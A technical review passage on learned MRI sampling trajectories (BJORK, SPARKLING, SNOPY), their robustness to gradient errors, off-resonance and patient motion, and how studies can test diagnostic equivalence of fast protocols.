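PILOT, which Weiss, Senouf and colleagues (2019), in *PILOT*, introduced, trains a path and a reconstruction network together and penalises paths that break the hardware limits. BJORK does the same with a different network and a different description of the path. The training objective in both has the form

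$$\text{image error} \;+\; \mu_1 \sum_i \max(|g_i| - g_{\max},\,0) \;+\; \mu_2 \sum_i \max(|s_i| - s_{\max},\,0),$$

where $g_i$ and $s_i$ are the gradient strength and slew rate at each point on the path. Each penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the excess.

Early versions of PILOT moved every sample separately. Moving one sample without its neighbours creates a kink that breaks the slew-rate limit, so the path tended to stay close to its starting shape. BJORK instead moves the control values of its B-splines. Training might start with one control value for every 64 samples, which gives a 1,280-sample spoke about 20 control values in each direction. Changing one bends a long stretch of the path. Training then halves the spacing in stages to add finer detail. Later versions of PILOT also use splines.

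These penalties are soft, so a finished path may still exceed a limit slightly. The SNOPY paper recommends training with limits a little below the scanner's real ones and checking the path before programming it.

SPARKLING enforces the limits by projection, which means that after each update it replaces the path with a nearby one that obeys them. In the original method, the user chooses how densely to sample each region of k-space, and the algorithm pulls samples towards that density while pushing them away from each other to avoid clusters and gaps. *Jointly Learning Non-Cartesian k-Space Trajectories and Reconstruction Networks* uses the projection step while training the trajectories together with a reconstruction network.

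SNOPY can also keep the path's shape fixed and learn only the angles at which the scanner repeats it. This removes most of the design freedom, but the resulting pattern is much easier to run on a scanner.

### How large are the gains?

The fairest comparison for BJORK is with SPARKLING, because both use the full freedom of the gradients. These are the PSNRs in dB for 1,520 simulated test slices. Wang and colleagues retrained the reconstruction network for every path.

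| Starting path | Standard path | SPARKLING | BJORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 spokes | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| 24 spokes | 34.1 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| 32 spokes | 35.0 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| 8 spirals | 40.9 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

SPARKLING achieves more than half of BJORK's gain in every row, without learning from any images. Most of the benefit seems to come from bending the path to fill the gaps. Learning from images adds 0.2 to 0.9 dB, similar to the gain of scan-adaptive masks over the best hand-designed masks.

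BJORK's learned path also barely overlaps with its own mirror image across the centre of k-space. When an image has no phase variation, mirrored points carry the same information, so the path avoids measuring it twice. However, the training data came from spin-echo scans, which have little phase variation. The symmetry is weaker in gradient-echo scans, so the path could lose some of this advantage there, although BJORK still gave fewer artefacts than the alternatives when tested with a gradient-echo sequence.

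The simulation left out the field errors that build up during a long readout. This matters for the bottom row of the table, where eight ordinary spirals score 4 dB higher than 32 learned spoke-like curves, with a quarter of the excitations and about a fifth fewer samples. Each spiral takes about 16 ms to read, compared with 5 ms for a spoke, so the omission favors the spirals. The paper shows scanner images only for the spoke-based paths.

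In SNOPY's simulation of knee scans at R = 8, bending the spokes of a 3D radial pattern raised PSNR from 28.2 to 32.3 dB with a conventional reconstruction, and from 30.1 to 33.6 dB with a neural network. The learned path with the conventional reconstruction gave a PSNR more than 2 dB higher than the ordinary spokes with the network. The baseline was again a standard, untuned path.

### When the scanner follows a different path

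Gradient coils respond slightly late, and eddy currents distort the field further. At 40 mT/m the scanner moves 42.58 × 0.04 = 1.7 cycles per metre through k-space every microsecond, so a 1-microsecond delay shifts every sample by that distance. With a 24 cm field of view, the grid spacing is 1/0.24 = 4.2 cycles per metre, so the shift is about 40 per cent of a grid step.

On a Cartesian scan that reads every line in the same direction, all the samples shift by the same amount. A uniform shift in k-space changes only the phase of the image, and radiologists normally look at the magnitude, so the error is invisible. (Scans that read alternate lines in opposite directions, such as echo-planar imaging, are an exception.)

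On a radial scan, each spoke shifts along its own direction. Spokes that run in opposite directions along the same line end up 3.4 cycles per metre apart, about 80 per cent of a grid step. The spokes no longer cross at the point used in reconstruction, which causes streaks, blurring and uneven brightness. On a spiral or a free curve, the direction of the shift changes from sample to sample.

*Design of 3D Non-Cartesian Trajectories for Fast Volumetric MRI* (2025) calls Cartesian scans "immune" to gradient delays, eddy currents and uneven fields. "Tolerant" would be more accurate, because uneven fields still distort Cartesian images and large jumps between distant lines can induce harmful eddy currents.

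The correction is simple for straight spokes. The scanner measures the same spoke in both directions, and software finds the peak of the signal in each. The delay moves the two peaks in opposite directions, so the shift is half the distance between them. *Time Efficient 3D Radial UTE Sampling with Fully Automatic Delay Compensation* describes an automatic correction for 3D radial scans on a clinical 3-tesla scanner.

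Free curves need more work, such as measuring the path the scanner actually follows. Wang and colleagues measured BJORK's path by exciting a thin beam, 2 mm × 2 mm, in a water phantom and averaging 30 repetitions. Reconstructing the phantom with the planned path produced more artefacts than using the measured path. They published images of the difference but no scores, so the loss in decibels is unknown.

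The measurement has to be repeated for every new waveform, although a hospital could do it while the scanner is idle. Magnetic field probes are faster and more accurate but require special hardware. Another option is to measure the gradient system's response once and use it to predict the real path for any waveform. A scan-adaptive curve would probably need this kind of model, because the software chooses the path after the patient is in the scanner, so the path can't be calibrated in advance.

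Correction gives the reconstruction software the samples' actual positions, but it cannot move the samples back to their planned ones. Any gap that the distortion leaves in the planned coverage therefore remains. Wang and colleagues suggest simulating the gradient errors during training so that the learned path is less sensitive to them.

### Off-resonance blurring

Some tissue emits signal at slightly the wrong frequency. Fat resonates about 430 Hz away from water at 3 tesla, and air-filled spaces such as the sinuses disturb the magnetic field around them. These signals drift out of phase during the readout, by the frequency error multiplied by the elapsed time.

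In BJORK's 5.12 ms readout, the phase of fat drifts by 2.2 cycles. In a Cartesian scan, this would shift the fat 2.2 pixels along the readout direction, an artefact radiologists know well. On spokes, the shift has a different direction for each spoke, so the fat smears out. In a 16 ms spiral, the drift is about 7 cycles, and even a field error of 100 Hz causes a drift of 1.6 cycles, compared with 0.5 in the shorter readout.

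Bydder (2021) warns that the artefacts of radial scans that start at the centre of k-space can mimic anatomy or disease, and that they look different from their Cartesian equivalents.

The usual remedy for fat is to suppress its signal. Wang and colleagues used a fat-saturation pulse when they scanned people with BJORK. *Real-Time Gradient Waveform Design for Arbitrary k-Space Trajectories* (2025) presents a method for computing fast gradient waveforms for any given path and tests it on a phantom and one healthy knee, using a pulse that excites only water. That pulse made each repetition considerably longer. The study left it out of the Cartesian comparison scan because that scan needs many more excitations and would have taken too long. Counting readouts alone can therefore overstate the time a non-Cartesian scan saves.

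Fat suppression does not correct errors in the water signal caused by an uneven field. Software can correct these errors if it has a map of the field, but the phase error depends on both position and time, so a single Fourier transform no longer describes the scan. A common solution is to split the readout into short segments and transform each one separately, which multiplies the computing time. *Deep learning-assisted model-based off-resonance correction for non-Cartesian SWI* combines this kind of correction with a neural network to make it faster for SPARKLING scans.

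Neither BJORK nor SNOPY included uneven fields in training. The SNOPY paper notes that including them might produce more robust paths, but that typical errors differ between scanners.

### Reconstruction time

An ordinary fast Fourier transform needs data on a regular grid. For spokes and curves, software uses the non-uniform fast Fourier transform (NUFFT), which includes interpolation between the measured positions and a finer grid. Iterative reconstruction repeats the NUFFT many times. *An Augmented Lagrangian Based Compressed Sensing Reconstruction for Non-Cartesian Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Akçakaya, Nam and colleagues, 2014) describes the computing time as an obstacle to using compressed sensing with non-Cartesian scans.

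The unrolled network in the SNOPY study has six stages, each with 20 steps that compare the image with the measured data. Each step requires a forward and a backward non-uniform fast Fourier transform (NUFFT) for every coil, so a scan with 16 coils requires 6 × 20 × 2 × 16 = 3,840 NUFFTs of a 3D volume. Toeplitz embedding is much faster because it replaces each pair of NUFFTs with ordinary Fourier transforms on a larger grid.

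Training is even harder, because the software must also work out how the error changes when each sample moves. In a 2D test, Wang and colleagues cut the memory needed for SNOPY from 5.7 GB to 136 MB and the time from 10.4 to 0.2 seconds, partly by using a less accurate NUFFT. Learning the 3D knee path still took about 240 hours on one graphics processor. This training would have to be repeated for each new type of scan, though not for each patient.

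### Results from real scanners

The SNOPY path with the 4 dB simulated gain has not been run on a scanner in the published work. It consists of 1,024 differently shaped readouts, and the team's GE scanner lacked the memory for hundreds of distinct waveforms, so the team tested two simpler designs.

The first kept the spokes straight and learned 1,280 rotation angles for a "stack of stars", a 3D pattern made of layers of spokes. In four healthy volunteers at R = 6, the learned angles gave an average PSNR of 39.23 dB against a full scan, compared with 37.84 dB for the best existing angle scheme. This gain of about 1.4 dB was measured on real accelerated scans, a result the AutoSamp, BJORK and LARO tests do not provide. Both versions used the same conventional reconstruction, so the gain comes from the sampling. The training scans came from a different type of sequence. However, four volunteers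 is a very small sample, and the study included no one with a known disease.

The second design smoothed a path for functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, to reduce nerve stimulation. Three volunteers' ratings of the sensation fell from "strong" to "mild". To preserve the image contrast, the training penalised paths that crossed the centre of k-space at the wrong time.

The 3D version of SPARKLING, which samples along freely shaped curves, has been run on scanners. *Optimizing full 3D SPARKLING trajectories for high-resolution T2*-weighted Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2021) reports scans of one healthy 25-year-old man at 3 tesla. The researchers judged the image at R = 15 comparable to a Cartesian scan with fourfold parallel imaging, and the image at R = 20 slightly noisy. In simulations with the same volunteer's data, SSIM was 0.964 at R = 10, above 0.9 at R = 20 and 0.792 at R = 40.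 Amor, Ciuciu and colleagues (2024) compared the method with a standard functional MRI sequence in six healthy volunteers at 7 tesla in *Non-Cartesian 3D-SPARKLING vs Cartesian 3D-EPI encoding schemes*.

A compromise is to keep the readouts straight and parallel but let their positions move off the grid, as AutoSamp does. Timing errors then shift all the lines equally, as in a Cartesian scan. Tang, Rivera-Rivera and colleagues used this approach in *Fast 3D Neuro T2-FLAIR with Learned Sampling* for FLAIR, a brain scan that shows white-matter lesions. They trained on 16 cases and ran six prospective scans of 1 minute 39 seconds each, at R of about 9.2. Poisson-disc sampling left the most visible aliasing, and a learned pattern with noise added during training gave the best images. Mean squared error was not sensitive to the structured artefacts in the Poisson-disc images, and the team suggested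 a reader study as a next step.

### How radial imaging reached the clinic

Radial sampling is much older than learned curves. Paul Lauterbur made the first MRI images in 1973 from projections, which correspond to spokes in k-space. But Cartesian scanning became the standard because it tolerates imprecise gradient timing and is easy to reconstruct. Many radial sequences stayed in research for decades because they needed manual calibration or a separate computer for reconstruction. PROPELLER, which rotates "blades" made of several parallel lines, did become a commercial product.

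This changed with a stack-of-stars sequence that technicians could run like any other. By 2014 it was on nine clinical scanners, and the hospital had archived more than 5,000 patient datasets from it. The scans showed what could go wrong in daily practice, although radiologists did not use them for their primary readings. The table compares the solutions to these problems with what a free 3D curve would need.

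| Problem | Stack of stars | Free 3D curves |
|---|---|---|
| Timing errors | A few calibration spokes during the warm-up pulses, with no extra scan time | A measurement of every waveform, or a model of the gradient system |
| Off-resonance | Fat suppression | Fat suppression, plus field correction for long readouts |
| Reconstruction | Slice by slice, in parallel, on the scanner | The whole volume at once |
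| Gradient waveforms | One spoke, rotated | Up to 1,024 in SNOPY's simulated scan |

The most common cause of poor images was receiver coils far from the region of interest, which picked up signal there and spread it across the image as streaks. None of the simulations of learned paths cover this problem. The fix was to teach technicians to switch those coils off before each scan.

Radial scans also need more readouts than Cartesian ones, about π/2 times as many for full coverage. The stack-of-stars liver scan took 60 to 90 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 seconds for the breath-hold scan it replaced. The longer scan was worthwhile because patients could breathe during it, and motion on a radial scan mostly causes blurring and streaks rather than ghost copies.

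GRASP made radial MRI faster. It rotates each spoke by 111.25 degrees from the previous one, so any run of consecutive spokes covers k-space fairly evenly, and software can divide a continuous scan into time frames afterwards. It combines this sampling with parallel imaging and compressed sensing. At first, the reconstruction had to run on an external computer. *GRASP MRI*, by Feng, Block and colleagues, describes the method's move from research to clinical use over about a decade.

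Radial imaging is now an established option for patients who can't hold their breath, but Slabiak (2026) reports in *A ‘Paradox’ at the Heart of Radial MRI* that the overwhelming majority of clinical scans are still Cartesian. Li Feng, one of GRASP's developers, asked in a recent review why radial MRI did not become dominant after decades of research. He thinks a new technique needs widely applicable practical benefits as well as technical novelty. Each new use also needs its own evidence. *Comparison of radial versus cartesian k-space sampling in T1-weighted MRI* (2025) set out to test radial scans of the thoracic spine after contrast injection because their clinical value there was still unverified.

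Optimised curves are much further behind in clinical validation. No published study seems to have had radiologists compare a SPARKLING, PILOT, BJORK or SNOPY scan with a standard scan in a large group of patients. The closest is a conference abstract by Massire, G R and colleagues, *Compressed sensing accelerated susceptibility-weighted imaging at 3T with SPARKLING*, which looks for good settings for a scan that shows bleeding and iron in the brain.

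Wave-CAIPI, a hand-designed curve, has gone further. It adds a corkscrew motion to each Cartesian readout, which spreads the aliasing so that the coils can separate it more easily. In *Validation of Highly Accelerated Wave–CAIPI SWI Compared with Conventional SWI*, Conklin, Longo and colleagues tested it for the same type of brain scan in 246 consecutive adults at 3 tesla. Each patient had both the Wave-CAIPI scan, which was three to five times faster, and one of two conventional scans. A similar study at 1.5 tesla included 172 patients. The same study design would work for a learned path if the scanner could load it.

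## What happens when the patient moves?

Most people scanned in tests of learned patterns were healthy volunteers, who can usually lie still when asked. Patients who are in pain, confused or very young often can't. If they move partway through a scan, the lines measured before and after the movement come from two different positions.

### How often patients move, and what it costs

The best-known figures come from Jalal Andre and colleagues at the University of Washington, who reviewed one week of scans from April 2014 on three scanners, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Patient Movement During MRI Expensive for Radiology* (2015). Of 1,238 sequences (the separate scans that make up an examination), 203, or 16 per cent, had moderate or severe motion artefacts, as Radiology Business' *Patient motion during MRI is $115,000 problem* reports. Staff repeated 68 sequences, which affected just under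 20 per cent of patients. Significant artefacts appeared in 29.4 per cent of inpatient and emergency examinations, compared with 7.5 per cent of outpatient ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Your Donations in Action*.

Andre's team estimated that patient movement costs 115,000 dollars per scanner per year, according to Health Imaging's *Patient movement during MRI*. A 2020 study estimated 364,000 dollars, according to Ravanelli, Vande Berg and colleagues (2026) in *Deep Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction in Head and Neck Imaging*, an article in a Siemens magazine. The 2020 study included 173 people having a dementia protocol and 55 children having a brain tumour protocol, according to its abstract in Physician's Weekly. Because the two studies' samples are so different, the threefold gap between their estimates is probably weak evidence about whether patients now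 move more.

Movement can also change the diagnosis. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, studied 775 people with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. Two readers agreed on motion artefacts in 7.4 per cent of the scans, though individual readers saw them in anywhere from 11 to 25 per cent. In 12.4 per cent of scans, a sequence was repeated. Radiology reports were right about haemorrhage in 99.7 per cent of the scans without artefacts and 93.0 per cent of those with them. Only 57 scans had artefacts, and the reports made four errors on them, missing two of three bleeds and raising two false alarms. The accuracy of a commercial AI detection tool fell from 88 to 67 per cent, and 18 of its 19 errors on scans with artefacts were false alarms. Accuracy for ischaemic strokes and tumours did not fall significantly.

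### The same movement at two different moments

If a patient shifts by a distance $\Delta$ and turns by a rotation $Q$, the scanner measures

$$s_{\text{moved}}(k) = e^{-2\pi i\,k\cdot\Delta}\; s(Q^{-1}k),$$

where $s(k)$ is the signal it would have measured at position $k$ from the patient in the original position. The first factor is a phase ramp: the shift moves the crests of every stripe pattern, and moves them by a larger fraction of a cycle when the stripes are finer. The rotation turns k-space by the same angle as the patient, so the scanner reads a different place from the one it was aiming at.

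Movement before the first line is acquired does no harm, because all the lines are then acquired with the patient in the same, slightly different position. Movement causes problems when some lines are acquired in one position and some in another.

Suppose the field of view is 240 mm and the scanner reads 240 lines in order, from line −120 at one edge of k-space to line 119 at the other. Just before line 0, the patient slides 2 mm along the phase-encoding direction and stays there. Each line $n$ read after that has an extra phase of 360° × $n$ × 2/240, or 3$n$ degrees. That is 30° at line 10 and 180° at line 60, which swaps crests and troughs. The half of k-space read after the movement, including half of the strong central lines, is inconsistent with the half read before it.

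If the patient makes the same movement just before line 80, only the last 40 lines are inconsistent with the rest, and they contain little signal. For an object with a sharp outline, such as a head, the signal in a line falls roughly in proportion to its distance from the centre. On that assumption, the movement at line 0 affects only three times as many lines as the one at line 80 but causes about 24 times the total squared error. *A Novel Approach for Correcting Multiple Discrete Rigid In-Plane Motions Artefacts* (2020) gives the general rule that, for a single movement during a fast spin-echo scan, artefacts get worse the more evenly the movement splits the centre of k-space between the two positions.

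The result therefore depends on the order in which the scanner reads the lines, as well as on the mask. A scan that reads the centre first would have collected the important lines by the halfway point, so a movement then would do less damage, but a movement in the first few seconds would do more.

Rotations also leave gaps in the data. After a 5° turn, a sample 100 grid steps from the centre lands almost nine steps from its intended place. If the angle is known, software can assign the sample to its correct position, but some regions will have been measured twice and others not at all. The formula covers only rigid movement, so it suits heads much better than hearts or abdomens.

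### Ghosts and streaks

On a Cartesian scan, the mismatch between lines produces ghosts, which are displaced copies of the anatomy along the phase-encoding direction. In the simplest case, the body switches between two positions from one line to the next. The error then repeats every two lines and produces a faint copy half a field of view away. Skipping every second line produces a copy in the same place for the same reason.

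Every radial spoke passes through the centre of k-space, so a radial scan measures the strongest signal repeatedly as the patient moves. *Optimization of MR Fingerprinting for Free-Breathing Quantitative Abdominal Imaging* (2020) uses radial sampling because this repetition averages out movement and because undersampling produces streaks, which are less objectionable than ghosts.

*Which K-Space Sampling Schemes is good for Motion Artifact Detection* (2021) found that movement affected images least with spiral sampling, and less with radial than with Cartesian sampling. This was based partly on classifiers trained to detect movement, which were less sensitive on non-Cartesian images. A drawback is that staff may also find it harder to notice that a patient moved, and so be less likely to repeat the scan.

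A learned curve might keep some of this protection if every readout still crosses the centre, but a learned Cartesian mask lacks it because it normally measures each central line only once.

### Less time to move, less data to spare

The obvious benefit of a learned pattern is a shorter scan, which gives the patient less time to move. If a patient moves at random, once every five minutes on average, the chance of no movement is about 45 per cent during a four-minute scan and 82 per cent during a one-minute scan. In Krag and colleagues' data, sequences with motion artefacts lasted 210 seconds on average and those without lasted 175 seconds, though the two groups also differed in sequence type. Readers also saw less motion artefact on the two-minute brain protocol mentioned earlier than on the ten-minute one.

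Faster scanning doesn't solve the motion problem for everyone. *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children* covers 404 brain examinations in children under six. About three quarters took less than two minutes, yet 40 per cent had pronounced motion artefacts, rising to 56 per cent in babies under one. Only one examination was unusable, so the speed seems to have helped mainly because staff could quickly repeat a spoiled sequence and the images only had to answer a limited question. Ravanelli and colleagues used AI reconstruction to cut a head and neck scan from 2 minutes 30 seconds to about 50 seconds in 52 patients. Five blinded radiologists gave the slow and fast versions nearly the same average artefact score, 2.61 and 2.55 on a three-point scale.

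With a sparser pattern, each movement spoils a larger share of the data. In the earlier example of 320 lines read 16 at a time, the complete scan has 20 excitations, so discarding a spoiled one loses 5 per cent of the lines. At R = 4 there are only five excitations, so discarding one loses 20 per cent and raises R to 5. If that excitation held the central lines, the software has to keep it even though it is spoiled.

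Discarding lines is risky even when the patient was still. *Motion-Robust T2\* Quantification from Gradient Echo MRI with Physics-Informed Deep Learning* (2025) compares several methods that detect and drop lines corrupted by motion. On scans with no apparent movement, one of the older methods dropped many central lines, which sometimes caused severe artefacts. The paper's own method preserved image quality.

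Other designs measure more than a still patient would need. *Accelerated Motion-Aware MR Imaging via Motion Prediction from K-Space Center* (2019) describes a scan that repeatedly measures the centre of k-space while collecting the outer parts. Software uses the central data to track movement, including changes in the body's shape, and to correct the outer data. *Motion corrected MRI with DISORDER* (2019) spreads the samples from each part of the scan widely over k-space and uses the overlap between coils to work out the patient's position. This method assumes the patient stays roughly still for much of the scan.

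Training on still images does not favour either kind of redundancy. Measuring the centre a second time barely improves a simulated image of someone who never moves, so training will place those lines elsewhere. BJORK's paths avoid even the partial repetition between mirrored points.

### When early data choose the later lines

Scan-adaptive patterns, such as those of Dhar and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues, have an additional weak point because the scanner reads the central lines first and the software uses them to choose the rest. If the patient moves during those first lines, the software chooses a pattern to suit an image that is partly artefact, and the corrupted lines also go into the reconstruction.

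If the patient turns just after the scanner acquires the central lines, the selected lines, which were right for the old position, will cover different spatial frequencies of the anatomy.

A bad choice probably does limited damage when the method picks from a collection of sensible masks, because even ideal masks gained little over the best fixed one in SUNO's knee tests. A mismatched mask could still do worse than a fixed one, but the spoiled central lines would usually matter more than the choice of mask. Methods that choose lines in several rounds are harder to reason about, since each round could compound the previous round's error. The 2026 method that divides its lines between slices uses data from the whole volume, so movement in a few slices could change how many lines the others get.

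Measuring the central lines again at the end would reveal a movement, but it would add a lot of scan time, because the centre takes up about a third of the lines in SUNO's knee masks at R = 4. Repeating just two or three of them would be a quicker check.

Gautam and colleagues trained their heart-film version on fully sampled series, in which each frame combines data from several heartbeats or a slower scan. An irregular heartbeat or a failed breath-hold would make the first frame a poor guide to the later ones.

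### Experiments with simulated and real movement

Klug, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MotionTTT*, tested how well software can repair a fast 3D brain scan after rigid head movement. They first trained a U-Net on still scans only. For a new scan, the software then searches for the movement that makes the network's output agree with the data:

$$\min_m\ \frac{\lVert A(m)\, f\bigl(A^{\dagger}(-m)\,y\bigr) - y \rVert_1}{\lVert y \rVert_1}.$$

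Here $y$ is the measured data, and $m$ holds three shifts and three rotations for every shot (a batch of lines read in quick succession). $A^{\dagger}(-m)$ undoes the assumed movement and makes an image with the missing lines set to zero, $f$ is the network, and $A(m)$ simulates scanning the moving patient. The mismatch is large when $m$ is wrong, because the network was trained only to clean up scans without motion. At the end, the software discards any shots that still don't fit the data.

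In one experiment at R = 4, Klug and colleagues simulated five movements of up to 5 mm and 5°, each during a shot, and changed only the order of the lines.

| Order of the lines | PSNR (dB) | Lines discarded, out of 9,078 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.05 | 197 |
| Alternating between outer and central lines | 36.06 | 177 |
| Interleaved (each shot sweeps across k-space) | 35.67 | 516 |
| Linear (from one edge to the other) | 33.52 | 3,389 |

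The linear order caused a loss of 2.5 dB, more than most learned masks gain over good hand-designed ones. Part of that loss is specific to this method, which discarded whole shots at the start and end of the scan despite being given the correct position for them. It apparently did so because those shots contain only fine detail, which the network reconstructs less accurately. Random orders may also cause the eddy currents described earlier.

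The team also varied the acceleration, R. Under the most severe movement, the software discarded 2.5 of 100 shots at R = 2, 2 of 50 at R = 4 and 0.12 of 25 at R = 8. Movement was therefore no harder to estimate with less data, at least with 12 coils and this hand-designed mask, because the software has fewer positions to estimate in a shorter scan. Image quality still fell as R rose. The simulation gave short and long scans the same number of movements, which puts the short ones at a disadvantage.

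Supplying the true movement did not fully restore the images, because rotation changes which parts of k-space the scan covers. The U-Net did better than compressed sensing when there was no movement, but slightly worse when movements were larger. Klug and colleagues suggest that this is because the U-Net was trained on a particular mask, which movement effectively changes. A network trained together with one learned pattern could be at least as vulnerable to movement.

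Simulated movement is also easier to correct than real movement. For *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) scanned eight healthy people at R = 4.94. Each had one scan lying still and three in which they turned or nodded their heads up to three times on instruction. The researchers matched eight severely affected real scans with eight simulated ones that looked about as bad, then applied MotionTTT to all 16. A blinded evaluator compared every corrected real scan with every corrected simulated one. The real scan had clearly more artefact left in 75 per cent of the 64 pairs, and the two were similar in the rest. This is only one person's judgement of 16 scans, but the simulated scan was not clearly worse in any pair. Simulations leave out effects such as the change in the magnetic field when a head turns.

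*Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss* (2026) points to the same problem in training. A network trained on real patient movement had higher SSIM than a version trained on simulated movement in both hospital cohorts that had reference images. A learned pattern trained with simulated movement to make it robust, as Alkan and colleagues suggest for AutoSamp, would need the same check against real movement.

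When a patient moves, there is often no motion-free scan to use as a reference. The review by Mai and colleagues describes a study by Sommer and colleagues, who applied a correction network to 28 clinical brain scans with real patient motion. No clean scan of these patients existed, so PSNR and SSIM would have been meaningless. Instead, two neuroradiologists scored the artefacts on a five-point scale without knowing which images the network had corrected, and the scores improved significantly with correction. Because they were scoring artefacts, the result does not establish that small lesions survived the correction.

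For continuous movement such as breathing, it is more practical to collect extra data and keep only the usable part. *Motion-Robust Deep Reconstruction for Free-Breathing Cardiac Cine MRI* (2026) does this with radial scans of the heart. Software sorts the spokes by heartbeat phase, discards those spoiled by breathing, and passes the rest to an unrolled network. The approach scored better than two established methods in volunteers, and the team has also run it on new patients in a hospital.

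None of these experiments used a learned sampling pattern. They show what can go wrong with fast scans and AI reconstruction in general, but not whether a learned pattern loses its advantage when the patient moves.

### What an adequate motion test would include

The first stage needs volunteers who move on cue. Each would first be scanned while still, then make the same movements during the learned pattern and a well-tuned hand-designed pattern of equal length. Because timing matters so much, the cues should come at set points in k-space, some during the central lines and some during the outer ones. For a scan-adaptive pattern, one cue should come while the scanner is reading the lines that determine the mask. A separate run with cues at fixed times after the scan starts would show how much a shorter scan helps by finishing before the patient moves.

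Researchers also need to measure the movement, because following the same instructions doesn't guarantee that people move equally in two scans. In *Improvement in diagnostic quality of structural and angiographic MRI of the brain*, volunteers followed the same script with and without a correction system that remeasured part of k-space after a movement. The recorded movement was greater with the system in 18 of 24 cases, though those scans also lasted longer.

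The still scan is a usable reference for moderate and severe movement. It is less reliable for mild movement, where Wang, Klug and colleagues found that a corrected image could look cleaner than the supposedly still one. Scores that need no reference are worse, because images that a network had smoothed too much scored better. Blinded readers should therefore look for specific structures as well as rate the artefacts. The *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset* has matched still and moving brain scans for practice.

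Volunteers who nod on cue poorly represent patients such as confused 80-year-olds, so the second stage needs consecutive patients, including inpatients and emergency cases. The analysis should include every patient who starts the scan, even those whose images are unusable. The main outcomes would be the share of patients who need a repeat and the share who leave without a diagnostic image. A trial needs about 200 patients in each group to detect a fall in the repeat rate from 20 to 10 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power.

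The repeat rate alone can mislead. A four-minute scan that staff repeat once for 20 per cent of patients takes 4.8 minutes on average, while a one-minute scan that they repeat once for half of patients takes 1.5 minutes. The trial should therefore also report total scanner time. Scanner log files can supply much of this data, and Health Imaging's *Modality log files show patient motion during MR exams costs radiology departments* describes a study that combined a month of logs with a neuroradiologist's motion scores. Logs from a single visit would miss patients called back for another scan or rescanned under anaesthesia, so the trial would have to follow patients after they go home. *Free induction decay navigator motion metrics for prediction of diagnostic image quality* leaves the costs of both out of its estimate of savings.

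## How can a study show that two MRI protocols are diagnostically equivalent?

Radiologists may miss more disease on a fast scan than on the scan it replaces, even if the fast scan looks sharp and free of motion. To test for this, researchers have radiologists read images from both protocols (a protocol is the set of scans and settings for an examination). In such a study, "equivalent" can mean four different things.

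| Question | Usual measure | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers like the images? | Ratings on a 4- or 5-point scale | Lesions missing from clean-looking images |
| Do readers detect disease as well? | Sensitivity, specificity or AUROC against an independent reference | Losses in diseases that few of the patients had |
| Do readers agree as much as before? | Interchangeability | Lesions that both protocols miss |
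| Do patients fare as well? | Health after treatment, in a randomised trial | Small harms, unless the trial is very large |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that readers correctly call positive. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that they correctly call negative.

### Ratings of image quality

In their cardiac cine study, Gautam and colleagues had blinded radiologists rate each combination of sampling pattern and reconstruction method from 1 (non-diagnostic) to 5 (excellent) on six criteria. The scan-adaptive masks got the highest ratings at R = 8, but each published score is an average over readers, slices and patients. If 99 images score 4 and one scores 1, the average is 3.97, so one patient's non-diagnostic image would barely change it.

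Ratings also depend on the reader. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training*, one neuroradiologist rated the accelerated images significantly higher than the standard ones on several measures. A second, who read scans from fewer of the patients, rated the standard images significantly better on noise and found no other significant differences.

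Familiarity also plays a part. Patricia Johnson, who led a knee study at New York University, said in an interview with the university's imaging centre, CAI2R, that some radiologists had found her team's AI reconstructions too smooth. The team added a little noise, which contained no information about the patient, and after that radiologists often couldn't tell the images from conventional ones. Johnson thinks this is about more than looks, because over-smooth images make radiologists worry that details are missing.

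Even a formal test on ratings needs a judgement about how big a drop matters. *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography* allowed a loss of 0.2 points, and notes that other CT studies have allowed 0.5 and that there is no consensus on the limit.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two protocols were equally good. In a small study, even a large difference could plausibly arise by chance, so the test can easily miss a serious loss of diagnostic performance.

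*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer*, a 2025 comparison of prostate protocols, had three readers and 98 cases. This sample size gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 in AUROC. By the same calculation, it would give only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 0.10.

van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, reported no statistically significant reduction in cancer detection at R = 6, with p = 0.08. But their 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in AUROC ran from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 12. The data therefore can't rule out a loss that most urologists would care about.

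Unfounded claims of equivalence are common. May, Guillerman and colleagues (2018), in *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies*, checked 112 comparison studies presented at a paediatric radiology meeting. In 36 of them, the investigators claimed equivalence or similarity without grounds, and none of the 112 had a design that could test for it.

### Non-inferiority and the number of patients

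A non-inferiority study assumes that the new protocol is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. Before it starts, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss in diagnostic performance they would accept. They can claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin.

Suppose one reader interprets both scans of $n$ diseased patients. Each patient counts as 1 if the reader finds the disease only on the old scan, −1 if only on the new scan, and 0 if the results match. The average of these numbers is the loss in sensitivity. If the two protocols are truly equal, its standard error is $\sqrt{\psi/n}$, where $\psi$ is the discordance: the share of diseased patients for whom the two readings differ. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the margin $\delta$ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors wide, so

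$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\psi}{\delta^2}.$$

With a discordance of 10 per cent and a margin of 5 points, the study needs $n$ = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 314 diseased patients. If 30 per cent of the patients scanned have the disease, the study must scan about 1,050 people with both protocols.

| Margin for sensitivity | Diseased patients | All patients at 30 per cent prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | about 6,500 |
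| 5 points | 314 | about 1,050 |
| 10 points | 79 | about 260 |

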